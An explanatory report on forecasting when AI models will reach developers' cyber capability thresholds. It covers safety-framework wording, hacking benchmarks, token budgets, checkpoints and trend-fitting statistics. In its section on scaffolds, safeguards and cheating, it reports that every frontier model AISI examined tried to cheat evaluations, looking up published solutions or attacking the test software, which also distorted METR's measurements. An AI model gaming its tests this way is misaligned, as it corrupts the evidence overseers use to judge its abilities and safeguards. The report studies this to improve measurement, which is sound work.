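# Forecasting when AI will reach cyber capability thresholds from few and noisy test results

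## What is a cyber capability threshold, and how is progress towards it measured?

A cyber capability threshold is a level of hacking ability at which an AI developer or a government says a model needs stronger safeguards. The large developers publish their thresholds in documents usually called safety frameworks, and test new models against them. Forecasts matter because safeguards take time to build. In August 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that its coming model GPT-6 Astra might have reached the company's highest cyber capability level. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it gave the model that rating. Earlier warning would have let the company do more of this work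 in advance.

Forecasters use three kinds of evidence to estimate when AI will reach a cyber capability threshold: successive models' scores on hacking tests, the length of tasks that models can complete (measured by how long the tasks take humans), and experts' numerical estimates. They also need to know what the threshold is, but its published wording leaves much of that unclear.

### Flaws, exploits and the course of an attack

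A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in the way someone has set it up, that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended. An exploit is a working method of using such a flaw. Once the software's maker learns of a flaw, it can issue a patch (a corrected version), and users who install the patch are safe from that exploit. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about, so there is no patch.

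A single exploit is rarely enough for an attack. Intruders who want to shut down a factory or steal a company's files usually have to gather information about the target, get in (through an exploit or by deceiving an employee), raise their access from ordinary user to administrator, move from machine to machine, and avoid detection throughout. Security specialists call this sequence a kill chain. Models can be much better at some steps than at others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from 22 short challenges run by Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for offensive ability. The model's average success rate was 100% in vulnerability research and exploitation, but 52% in evading detection.

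Finding a flaw and exploiting it are also separate abilities, although news reports often treat them as one. Finding a flaw means searching code for the few lines that could go wrong. Exploiting it means working out how to use a known flaw to take control of the program despite its protections. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, considers the two separately in reviewing the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose maker, Anthropic, restricted access in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. The review reports a clear jump over earlier models in exploiting flaws.

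The evidence of progress at finding vulnerabilities is less clear. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free usage to the search, and older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, heavily audited networking software that AI scanners had reportedly already searched, the new model found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the improvement was more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter. Skill at exploiting flaws helps with finding them, since a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real.

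A computer can check whether an exploit works, but someone has to confirm that a reported flaw exists and is the one the test is about. In June 2026, Epoch AI knew of no test of finding flaws in source code that still left room for higher scores. OpenAI has since used SEC-bench Pro, which covers 183 confirmed flaws in two JavaScript engines (the part of a browser that runs the code in web pages). OpenAI first had to improve the grading, because the public grader could not reliably match a model's finding to the right flaw. Trends in exploiting flaws therefore rest on firmer data than trends in finding them, and forecasts for a threshold that requires both are limited by the weaker data.

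### What the thresholds state

*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large AI developers, compares how the Forum's members word their thresholds. A developer could define a threshold by the computing power used in training, by the estimated probability and size of harm, or by the model's abilities. Most use abilities, which track danger better than computing power does and are easier to measure than risk. The Forum describes an emerging consensus on two abilities. One is "non-expert uplift", where the model significantly helps people with little training to carry out sophisticated attacks. The other is the autonomous attack, where the model carries out the whole operation alone.

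OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the most detailed pair of levels. A model is "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automatically finding and exploiting "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities. At this level, the concern is an increase in the kinds of attack that already happen, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases the model. A "Critical" model poses a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place while the model is still in development. The 2025 text also required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified what safeguards would be good enough.

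The wording for Critical has hardly changed since, with the September 2026 system card only replacing "a tool-augmented model" with "the model". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework in August, so the wording may change further.

Other companies define their thresholds differently. In the Forum's comparison, which uses wording from January 2026, Anthropic's threshold is the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Its examples are new chains of zero-day exploits, complex malware, and large, hard-to-detect intrusions. Google DeepMind's first cyber level applies when a model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". That harm depends on how many attackers would use the model and how well defenders would respond,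 so no test of the model alone could show that it has reached this level. Meta's threshold, the closest to a test specification, is automated end-to-end compromise of a fully patched corporate-scale network protected by multi-factor authentication.

In April 2026, Google DeepMind added "Tracked Capability Levels" in some domains. A commentary on the change, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new levels but objects that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

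Even a single company can describe the same level in different ways. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* explained High as covering models that can "develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems" or that meaningfully assist with complex, stealthy intrusions. This is stricter than the framework's own definition in one respect, because that definition does not mention zero-days, and looser in another, because the definition requires automation rather than assistance. A forecaster could therefore get two different dates for "High" depending on which text they used. An earlier forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had already called the High threshold "pretty vague" and said that Critical sounded extremely high.

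### The "Critical" definition, clause by clause

A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can, without human intervention, "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" that work "in many hardened real-world critical systems". The second is that, given only a high-level goal, it can devise "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" and carry them out from beginning to end.

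Parts of this threshold are well suited to testing. Testers can check whether an exploit is *functional* by running it, usually against a target that holds a secret the model can read only if the exploit works. To check whether it is a *zero-day*, they can ask the software's maintainers whether they knew of the flaw, though the answer arrives some time after the test. *Identify and develop* requires both of the abilities described above, so a test that gives the model a description of the flaw covers only *develop*.

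Most of the difficulty comes from the word *hardened*. It ordinarily describes a system with current patches and strong security controls, but hardening comes in degrees, and the Frontier Model Forum found limited agreement even on what counts as a security "best practice". The results for GPT-6 Astra show why the definition matters. In one of OpenAI's trials, the model broke into a browser that the company's experts later found to lack some of the public release's protections. The model then had to adapt its exploit to the official version, and succeeded. Irregular saw the same model exploit unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but recorded no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target. These findings can both be true because "hardened" has a different meaning in each.

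*Many* has no number attached. A laboratory can test a model on a handful of targets, but someone must then decide whether success on those carries over to the rest. *Critical systems* might mean the control computers of a power grid, or the browsers and operating systems that nearly everything else depends on. OpenAI's experts tested a browser and the core of an operating system. *All severity levels* presumably means "up to and including the most severe", since it would be odd to deny a model the rating for neglecting trivial bugs.

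To apply the clause on human help, testers must decide what a real attacker would have before starting. Help during the run is easier to measure, because testers can log every message a person sends. OpenAI's experts could supervise the model for safety and check its results, but could not give it ideas or steer its research. Before the run, though, they chose the target and supplied its source code, working builds and standard research tools. Someone attacking a browser has all of that, since the code of the major browser engines is public, but someone attacking a proprietary industrial controller mostly does not.

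In the condition on whole attacks, the test designer can fix what a *high-level goal* is by writing the prompt, but an expert has to judge whether a strategy is *novel* by comparing the model's plan with everything attackers have done before. Two experts may well disagree about whether a new combination of old steps is a new strategy.

The Forum advises basing the decision on accumulated evidence from several tests, but concedes that nobody yet knows which combination is enough. OpenAI's system card gives numerical cutoffs for its biology tests but not for any of its cyber tests. On one set of virology questions, for example, the cutoff is 31%, which is OpenAI's estimate of what an expert at the 80th percentile would score. Forecasting when a model will become Critical therefore partly means forecasting what a group of people at OpenAI will conclude.

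### The tests, from easy to hard

The tests used to measure progress can be roughly ordered by difficulty. The table lists the main levels, following descriptions by Epoch AI, OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum.

| Test | What the model gets | What counts as success | What is missing for "Critical" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question sets (CyberMetric, SecBench) | A question about security | The right answer | Any action at all |
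| Cybench | 40 puzzles from four hacking competitions | Finding the hidden flag | A real target |
| CyberGym | Descriptions of 1,507 past flaws | A crash that the patched program does not suffer | Control of the program; an unknown flaw |
| CVE-Bench | 40 web applications with known flaws | Any one of eight harmful outcomes | An unknown flaw; strong defences |
| ExploitBench | 41 known flaws in one JavaScript engine, with their patches | Share of 16 graded steps towards running code of the model's choice | Finding the flaw; a complete browser |
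| ExploitGym | 869 known flaws, each with an input that triggers it | Running code on the target, with no partial credit | Finding the flaw; in the default setting, standard protections |
| Cyber ranges | A foothold in a simulated network and an objective | Steps completed, or the whole attack | Real systems; usually, active defenders |

Question sets are cheap to run and easy to repeat, but they measure knowledge, so a model that answers well may still be unable to carry out any of what it describes.

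Capture-the-flag tasks require the model to act. Each is a self-contained hacking puzzle that the model solves by finding a hidden string, the flag. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, sorts its own tasks into four tiers of difficulty, from "technical non-expert" to "expert". These tasks are an imperfect stand-in for real hacking because the model is told that there is a flag to find, an assurance real attackers don't get, and because its training data may have included published solutions to old competitions. Scores from different tests can also be hard to compare. The Cybench figure is the average success rate of single attempts, whereas OpenAI made 16 attempts at each task in its own capture-the-flag set and reported the chance of at least one success in 12. OpenAI's measure is much more generous, so the same percentage on the two tests doesn't indicate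 equal ability.

CyberGym and CVE-Bench test models on flaws that once existed in real software, rather than on invented puzzles. In CyberGym the model only has to make the program crash, which shows that it can reach the flaw but not that it can do the harder work of turning a crash into control. CVE-Bench requires the model to cause actual harm, such as reading files that should be out of reach. OpenAI ran 34 of the benchmark's 40 applications in the "zero-day" configuration, which gives the model neither the source code nor a description of the flaw. Despite the name, these flaws have been publicly known for some time, and the model may have read about them in training.

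Of the tests that a computer can grade, exploit-development tests come closest to the wording of the threshold. Two of them, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, are scored very differently. On ExploitBench a model earns partial credit for reaching the flawed code, for causing a fault and for each further degree of control, and in OpenAI's version the credit accumulates over five attempts. ExploitGym gives no partial credit, and a second AI system checks that the model used the intended flaw and found no shortcut. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. ExploitGym's creators told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of the flaws in the original set of 898 allow a full exploit in the default setting. If the share is similar in the version OpenAI ran, the model exploited around two thirds of the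 flaws that could be fully exploited.

In a cyber range, the model has to carry out the successive steps of an attack. The UK institute's ranges are simulated networks of several machines with flaws that designers arranged into a chain, and the score is the average number of steps the model completes. OpenAI counted each of its 15 internal ranges as passed if any of 16 attempts reached the end. Counting steps gives forecasters a smoother curve, since a model can improve for a year without finishing a run, but counting completed attacks is closer to what the threshold describes. How closely a range resembles a hardened target depends on its design, and many ranges have had deliberate flaws and nobody monitoring the network.

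Two kinds of evidence do not fit on the ladder. The first is expert-led trials on real, current software, such as OpenAI's work with the browser, in which the model must find and exploit an unknown flaw. These trials come closest to the condition on exploits, but their targets change between trials, so their scores do not form a series that can be extrapolated. The second is controlled trials that compare people who have AI help with people who do not. These directly measure non-expert uplift, which is half of the consensus the Forum describes. The ladder's tests do not include a human attacker, so a trend in their scores bears mainly on the autonomous half.

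### A few dated scores and a sentence

On the UK AI Security Institute's apprentice-level cyber tasks, models succeeded just over 10% of the time in early 2024 and 50% of the time by late 2025, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. On OpenAI's capture-the-flag set, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to an OpenAI warning covered in Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

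A straight line through OpenAI's two points reaches 100% around the turn of the year, but no framework equates a full score with any threshold. OpenAI first treated a released model as High in February 2026, and by September it had retired the test because scores were too near the maximum to distinguish between models. The test had reached its limit near the High level, and its scores gave no information about how much further away Critical was.

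The crossing of a threshold is also hard to date. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical. It concluded on 1 September that the model was Critical, and released it on 3 September. The model presumably had the ability before anyone tested for it. A prediction of "a Critical model by the end of August" would be right or wrong depending on which of these events counts. So a forecaster has to choose which event to predict, pick a test, extrapolate its scores, and assume a score at which the threshold, which is defined in words, would be met. Past scores can be used to check the extrapolation, but the assumed score can't be checked until a company has declared a threshold crossed, and no company had done so for Critical before September 2026.

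## Why are the data so few and so noisy?

Forecasters usually fit a trend to the frontier series, the scores of the best model at each date, and that series is short. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) uses results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) for ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, and for only five models on a cyber range. The ten models came out between April 2025 and April 2026, and two pairs shared a release month, so fewer than ten can have been the best of their time.

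With so few data points, a single model can shift a trend. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), AISI tested this by leaving out one model at a time and re-estimating how long it took for the length of task that models can complete to double. The estimates stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which is a fairly small spread. Larger errors come from how testers run the tests, which versions of the models they get, and which tasks they have.

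### The token budget

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Testers limit the tokens a model may use in one attempt at a task, partly to control costs. Until late 2025, raising the limit made little difference for most models because they got stuck early.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), a joint study with Irregular, found that newer models no longer behaved this way. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both let the model condense its earlier work so that a long attempt fit in its working memory. The models released in November 2025 could use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, while older models gained less. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

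Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, or about five points per doubling. An attempt at the 50-million-token limit cost around $10 on average and never more than $60. An attacker could easily pay that, but testers find it harder because they need several attempts at each of many tasks.

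The token budget greatly affects a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in human expert time) that it completes at a given success rate. The AI safety research firm Lyptus Research estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex at 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. An online summary of the study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, adds that Lyptus reran only the tasks the model had failed.

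Rerunning only the failures saves money but exaggerates the benefit of the larger budget. If a model solves a task half the time regardless of budget, a second try after each failure raises its recorded success rate to 75%. Some of the increase from 3.1 to 10.5 hours may therefore be luck. But 10 million tokens is only a fifth of what AISI allowed, so the horizon might have kept rising with a larger budget.

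AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) estimates how the token limit affects the measured time horizon, using success rates at different token cutoffs. For the best models, the 80% horizon was roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours at 50 million. This sevenfold increase is 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the 4.7-month doubling time AISI had estimated in February. Two testers who gave the same model different token limits could therefore disagree by a year about how far AI has advanced.

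The token budget also changes the slope of the trend. Models need more tokens for tasks that take humans longer: thousands for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which only the newest models could have finished. No model completed "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network that AISI thinks would take an expert 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. For models released over the previous year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

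AISI nevertheless keeps a cap of 2.5 million tokens for its main series, partly to keep results comparable over time and partly because it can only calculate a time horizon if the model fails some tasks. The 80% horizon is the task length at which success drops to 80%, and without the cap the latest models succeed too often for AISI to find that point. But some of the failures under the cap occur only because the model ran out of tokens, so the capped horizon partly measures how efficiently a model uses tokens.

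AISI got the 14-hour figure from a penalised fit, a statistical method that gives a finite answer even when a model hardly ever fails. But the longest task in the suite in May was 12 hours. If AISI hadn't added longer tasks by July, the estimate lies outside the range of the data and depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting the whole curve of success against budget, because it shows what both poorly funded and well-funded attackers could do. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI can complete, takes a similar view in a research note. It considers a raw score fine where extra spending makes little difference, but says the measure has to take spending into account where scores keep rising.

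*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) applied lower spending limits to completed Cybench runs to compare the same attempts at different budgets. Larger budgets improved results, but much more for some models than for others. DeepSeek v4 Pro showed almost no gain, but only because its original run had a low spending limit and so contained little high-budget work to examine.

### Two versions of Claude Mythos Preview

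Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and outside testers may receive one that differs from the version customers get. This happened in April 2026, when AISI first tested an early checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, this checkpoint succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks and completed the range "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, but never finished AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower".

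On 30 April AISI published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which completed "The Last Ones" in 2 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, and *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites these scores as evidence that the two models were comparable.

AISI then received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. In May it reported that this checkpoint had completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 had completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts and had never completed "Cooling Tower". Epoch AI thinks the public argument over whether Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5 came partly from confusion between the two checkpoints. People who called the models equal were right about the early checkpoint, but Anthropic's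 partners had been using the stronger one since 7 April.

These differences are also small compared with chance variation. AISI's published figure for Mythos Preview on expert tasks fell from 73% to 68.6% during April, more than the 2.8-point gap between it and GPT-5.5. Even 6 successes in 10 against 3 in 10 is weak evidence, because two equally able models that each succeed about half the time would differ by at least that much in about a quarter of such comparisons. The case for the newer checkpoint depends more on its completing "Cooling Tower", which no other model had done, and on the other tests that Epoch AI collected.

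Checkpoints also make it harder to plot scores over time. A chart by release date would show two quite different scores for Mythos Preview on the same date. AISI concludes that a notable jump in ability doesn't require a new release.

### Scaffolds, safeguards and cheating

A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools and lets it work in steps. In an extreme example from *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, a model succeeded nine times out of nine with a specially designed scaffold and zero times out of nine when it worked autonomously. The scaffold took experts months to build, so the gap shows how much specialists can add, and most testers will see a much smaller improvement.

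Scaffolds also improve over time, so the trend in scores reflects better scaffolds as well as better models. On Irregular's hardest private tasks, the success rate rose from near zero in mid-2025 to about 60% by late autumn. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* attributes the rise to better reasoning, better training data and changes in scaffolds and tools, but does not separate their effects. AISI avoids part of the problem by keeping to a simple scaffold, but its results then understate what a determined attacker could get from the same model.

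Safeguards can distort scores more severely, because a model that refuses a task fails it. In a recent comparison of two cyber ranges, AISI switched off the developers' filters for dangerous requests, but the public doesn't get the models without them. OpenAI reports that, in its tests of attempts to persuade a model to comply, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests for forbidden hacking help and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%. An outsider testing the public versions might well have recorded a fall in hacking ability from Sol to Astra, even though Astra was much more capable.

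*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports that AISI found refusals and faulty tool use, among other quality problems, when it reviewed 6,390 transcripts of its tests. Someone who looked only at the pass rate would mistake these problems for a lack of ability.

Cheating inflates scores. A model might search the internet for a published solution or attack the software running the test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) found attempts by every model it examined. Rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI staff read transcripts before publishing scores and know of no cheating that got past this review, so the effect on AISI's published figures is probably small.

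The way cheating is scored can change a test result greatly. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon on software engineering tasks. Counting cheating attempts as failures gave 11.3 hours, discarding them gave 71 hours, and accepting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR regards none of the three as a robust measurement. Cheating is even harder to distinguish from legitimate work in a hacking test, where the assignment is to break into systems.

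### What developers choose to publish

Many of the scores in a long series come from the developers, who decide which tests to run, on which tasks, and how to count success. OpenAI publishes results mostly for the hardest tier of its capture-the-flag set, and it changed the set-up between its o3 and GPT-5 models, so the older and newer scores form two series. Anthropic's main measure for a test on financial software was the amount of simulated money stolen, but Epoch AI had to use the share of programs exploited in at least one of eight attempts instead.

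Repeated attempts raise a model's score. If a model has a chance *p* of success on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that succeeds 10% of the time in single attempts would score 57% with eight attempts and 72% with twelve. A forecaster who put these figures on one chart would mistake the effect of extra attempts for rapid progress.

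The gaps in the record are not random, though this doesn't prove that developers pick tests to look good or bad. Developers drop tests that their models have mastered, and older models rarely get run on the replacements. Some outside tests avoid this problem. For example, Irregular confirmed to Epoch AI that scores on CyScenarioBench, its test of complete attacks, are comparable between companies.

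### Saturation and faulty tasks

A test is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates models. Cybench went most of the way to saturation in under two years, as scores rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Irregular notes that most models still scored below 25% in late 2024. Some of the apparent sudden acceleration in 2025 comes from measuring progress in percentages.

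Suppose a model's odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) double every four months. Progress in this example is steady, but the score rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again.

| Months since start | Score | Gain over previous four months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | – |
| 4 | 18% | 8 points |
| 8 | 31% | 13 points |
| 12 | 47% | 16 points |
| 16 | 64% | 17 points |
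| 20 | 78% | 14 points |
| 24 | 88% | 10 points |
| 28 | 93% | 6 points |

A straight line fitted to the middle of this table reaches a full score by about month 25, but the last three rows alone look like a slowdown.

The example reaches about 80% after 21 months, close to what Cybench did, but it would put late 2024 at 35–40%, well above where most models were. So the scale explains part of the jump, and the rest may come from real acceleration, better scaffolds, or the way the record was put together. Irregular's chart includes scores on subsets of the 40 puzzles, and some older scores were corrected downward because the models had probably seen the answers in training. These corrections make the rise look steeper. The recent high scores also need care. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) gives about 82% for Claude Opus 4.5, but on Anthropic's own subset.

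Faulty tasks make scores level off sooner. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the task descriptions in CyberGym are too vague to identify the right flaw, so the highest achievable score is about 95%. A model that scores 93% has therefore solved about 98% of the solvable tasks. A forecaster who assumes a ceiling of 100% will think that the model still has room to improve and that progress is stalling. Epoch AI corrects for this by rescaling the scores, although it suspects that 95% is still too high. The correction is much larger for ExploitGym, where about a third of the flaws may not allow a full exploit.

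When a test saturates, its makers or users can build a harder one, but scores on the two versions can't be joined into a single trend. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis on a company blog. The model may have learned about the older flaws in training, or the recent ones may be harder.

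The measured improvement from one model to the next also depends on the test. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on challenges involving real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. The odds of success rose roughly tenfold, twofold and threefold, respectively. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on "hard" challenges than on "easy" ones, so human labels of difficulty may be a poor guide to what models find difficult, or there may have been too few challenges to tell.

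### Six long tasks

Forecasts depend most on the hardest tasks, but testers have the fewest of those. In May 2026, AISI's main suite contained only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. With a 2.5-million-token cap, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt with the cap, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed it.

A model that could solve 80% of all such tasks would solve six out of six randomly chosen ones about a quarter of the time, and a model that could solve only 61% would do so about once in twenty. The tested model's six successes therefore cannot show with any confidence that its 80% horizon is beyond eight hours. Because it had no failures, the results also give no upper limit on that horizon, which is why AISI's error bars for the two models extend very far upwards.

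The task lengths are also uncertain. AISI timed human experts on a little over a third of the tasks in its suite and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It has only a few timings for the six longest tasks. Timing these properly is expensive because each measurement takes at least a full working day from someone with rare skills, and another expert might be much faster or slower.

Other studies have relied on easier substitutes. In *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, Peters measured time horizons in June 2025 using estimates made with a lot of help from AI and one attempt per task. All of the longer tasks came from hacking competitions, and for some of them the only recorded human time was that of the first team to solve them. Peters accepts in a discussion of the study that the fastest team's time is shorter than a typical expert's, and that this may be a major reason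 the horizons came out so much lower than METR's for software.

### Errors that more runs do not remove

Repeating a test reduces only the random error that comes from the model's luck in each attempt. If a model scores 70% on 71 tasks with five attempts at each, and all 355 attempts are independent, the 95% margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way. If the model instead always solves some tasks and always fails the others, repeated attempts add no information and the margin is about 11 points, which only more tasks would reduce. AISI resamples both tasks and runs, so its published error bands account for variation between tasks as well as between attempts. AISI has also released optstop, a tool that it says keeps running a test where the results are uncertain and stops where they are stable.

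Repeating a test does not remove a bias that affects every run. If the token cap is too low, a thousand attempts will give a very precise estimate of a score that is too low. More attempts also won't correct for a weak scaffold, a faulty task or a wrong human timing, and none of these problems makes the error bars wider.

Some shared biases matter less for a trend than for a single score. If all the human times in a study are half their true values, every model's horizon is also halved, but the doubling time is unchanged. Errors in the times for only the longest tasks do change the doubling time, because only the newest models can do those tasks. The token cap also changes it, because it limits newer models more than older ones. AISI's doubling-time range of 4.1 to 5.0 months, found by leaving out one model at a time, applies only to results at 2.5 million tokens. If the whole trend were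 60% steeper, as it was for the past year's models at 50 million tokens, the doubling time would be about three months, well below that range.

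## How is a date derived from a handful of model releases?

Forecasters usually get a date by drawing a straight line through past results and extending it until it meets the threshold. A time horizon that doubles every few months curves ever more steeply upwards, but its logarithm rises in a straight line, since each doubling adds the same amount. With logarithms to base 2, one unit is one doubling, and the model is:

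log2(horizon) = *a* + *b* × time + error

Here *a* is the height of the line at the start, *b* is its slope in doublings per month, and the error is each model's distance from the line. The doubling time is 1/*b*. If the threshold is also a time horizon, the line reaches it at:

time = (log2(threshold) − *a*) / *b*

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) fits this model to METR's results on software tasks, and AISI fits it to hacking tasks. OpenAI's definition of Critical doesn't include a time horizon, so a forecaster has to choose one to represent that threshold.

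### Six invented releases

Suppose testers measure six models, released three months apart, each of which sets a new record.

| Months since first release | Measured horizon (minutes) | Horizon on the fitted line (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 8.7 | 6.1 |
| 6 | 12.7 | 9.2 |
| 9 | 13.3 | 13.9 |
| 12 | 15.8 | 21.1 |
| 15 | 33.8 | 32.0 |

The best-fitting line rises by 0.2 doublings a month, so the doubling time is 5 months. The errors around the line have a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, so a model's horizon is typically within a factor of 1.4 of the line. A threshold of 512 minutes, about eight and a half hours, is four doublings above the line's value at the last release, so the line reaches it 20 months after that release.

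How far to trust that figure depends partly on the uncertainty in the slope. The slope's standard error is the scatter divided by the square root of the sum of the release dates' squared distances from their average, or 0.5/√157.5 = 0.04. With only six points, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors each way, compared with 1.96 for a large sample. The slope is therefore 0.2 ± 0.11, or between 0.09 and 0.31 doublings a month, which gives a doubling time of 3.2 to 11 months.

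A confidence interval for the trend line at a given date is the range in which the true trend probably lies. A prediction interval is for a single new model, and it is wider because that model will also deviate from the trend. At the date of the last release, the confidence interval is ±1.0 doublings and the prediction interval is ±1.7. Twenty months later, they are ±3.1 and ±3.4. Far from the data, uncertainty about the slope matters much more than any one model's deviation from the trend.

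Finding the date at which a line reaches a given height is called inverse prediction. Fieller's theorem, a result about the ratio of two uncertain quantities, gives the interval. It keeps every date at which the threshold lies inside the confidence interval of the line. In the example, these are the values of *t*, in months since the first release, for which

|*a* + *bt* − log2(512)| ≤ 2.78 × 0.5 × √(1/6 + (*t* − 7.5)²/157.5)

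Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation with solutions at 24.9 and 69.3 months. The threshold is therefore 10 to 54 months after the last release. The range is 8 to 56 months if the forecaster uses the prediction interval, which applies to a single model reaching the threshold.

The interval extends 10 months before the central estimate and 34 months after it. It is lopsided because the formula divides by the slope. Raising the slope from 0.2 to 0.31 takes seven months off the 20-month wait, while lowering the slope by the same amount, to 0.09, adds about 25 months. Uncertainty about the line's height widens the interval further.

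In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues predicted that well-equipped models would score 90% on the hacking test Cybench in December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. Their best guess for expert-level scores on RE-Bench, a test of machine learning research with results for only eight models, was also December 2026, but the interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. Both intervals extend much further after the best guess than before it.

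The interval for the date can also have no upper end. With four releases instead of six, and the same spacing, slope and scatter, the interval for the slope would include zero. The data would then be compatible with a trend that never reaches the threshold, so the forecast should give an earliest date but no latest one.

More releases would make the estimate of the doubling time much more precise, but they take time to arrive. After twelve releases at the same pace, the interval would shrink from 3.2–11 months to 4.3–5.9 months. By then, 33 months would have passed since the first release, and the threshold would be two months away. Testing twice as many models within the original 15 months would narrow the interval less, to 3.7–7.6 months.

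### From 16 minutes to a working week

AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. A 40-hour working week is 150 times as long, or 7.2 doublings. If the task length doubles every 8 months, as AISI estimated in November 2025, a model would reach a working week after 58 months, in July 2030. AISI's February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months would shorten this to 34 months, or July 2028.

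The second estimate barely depends on any single model, since leaving one out gives doubling times of 4.1 to 5.0 months and moves the 34 months only to between 30 and 36. The invented series depends more on single models, and removing its first release raises the doubling time from 5 months to 7.1. A slope is influenced most by the earliest and latest models and little by an unusual result in the middle. But leaving out one model at a time cannot reveal a problem that all the models share. If every model since late 2024 gained from the same new training method, and that method can add little more, each of the shortened series will still show the fast trend.

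In METR's software results, the choice of period affects the doubling time more than the choice of tasks. METR (2026) re-estimated its time horizons with more tasks and found a doubling time of 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. Changing the tasks shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, five doublings short of a 167-hour working month. Those doublings would take 32, 21 or 14 months, depending on the starting year used for the trend. METR corrected an error in its fitting in March 2026, which changed its measurements.

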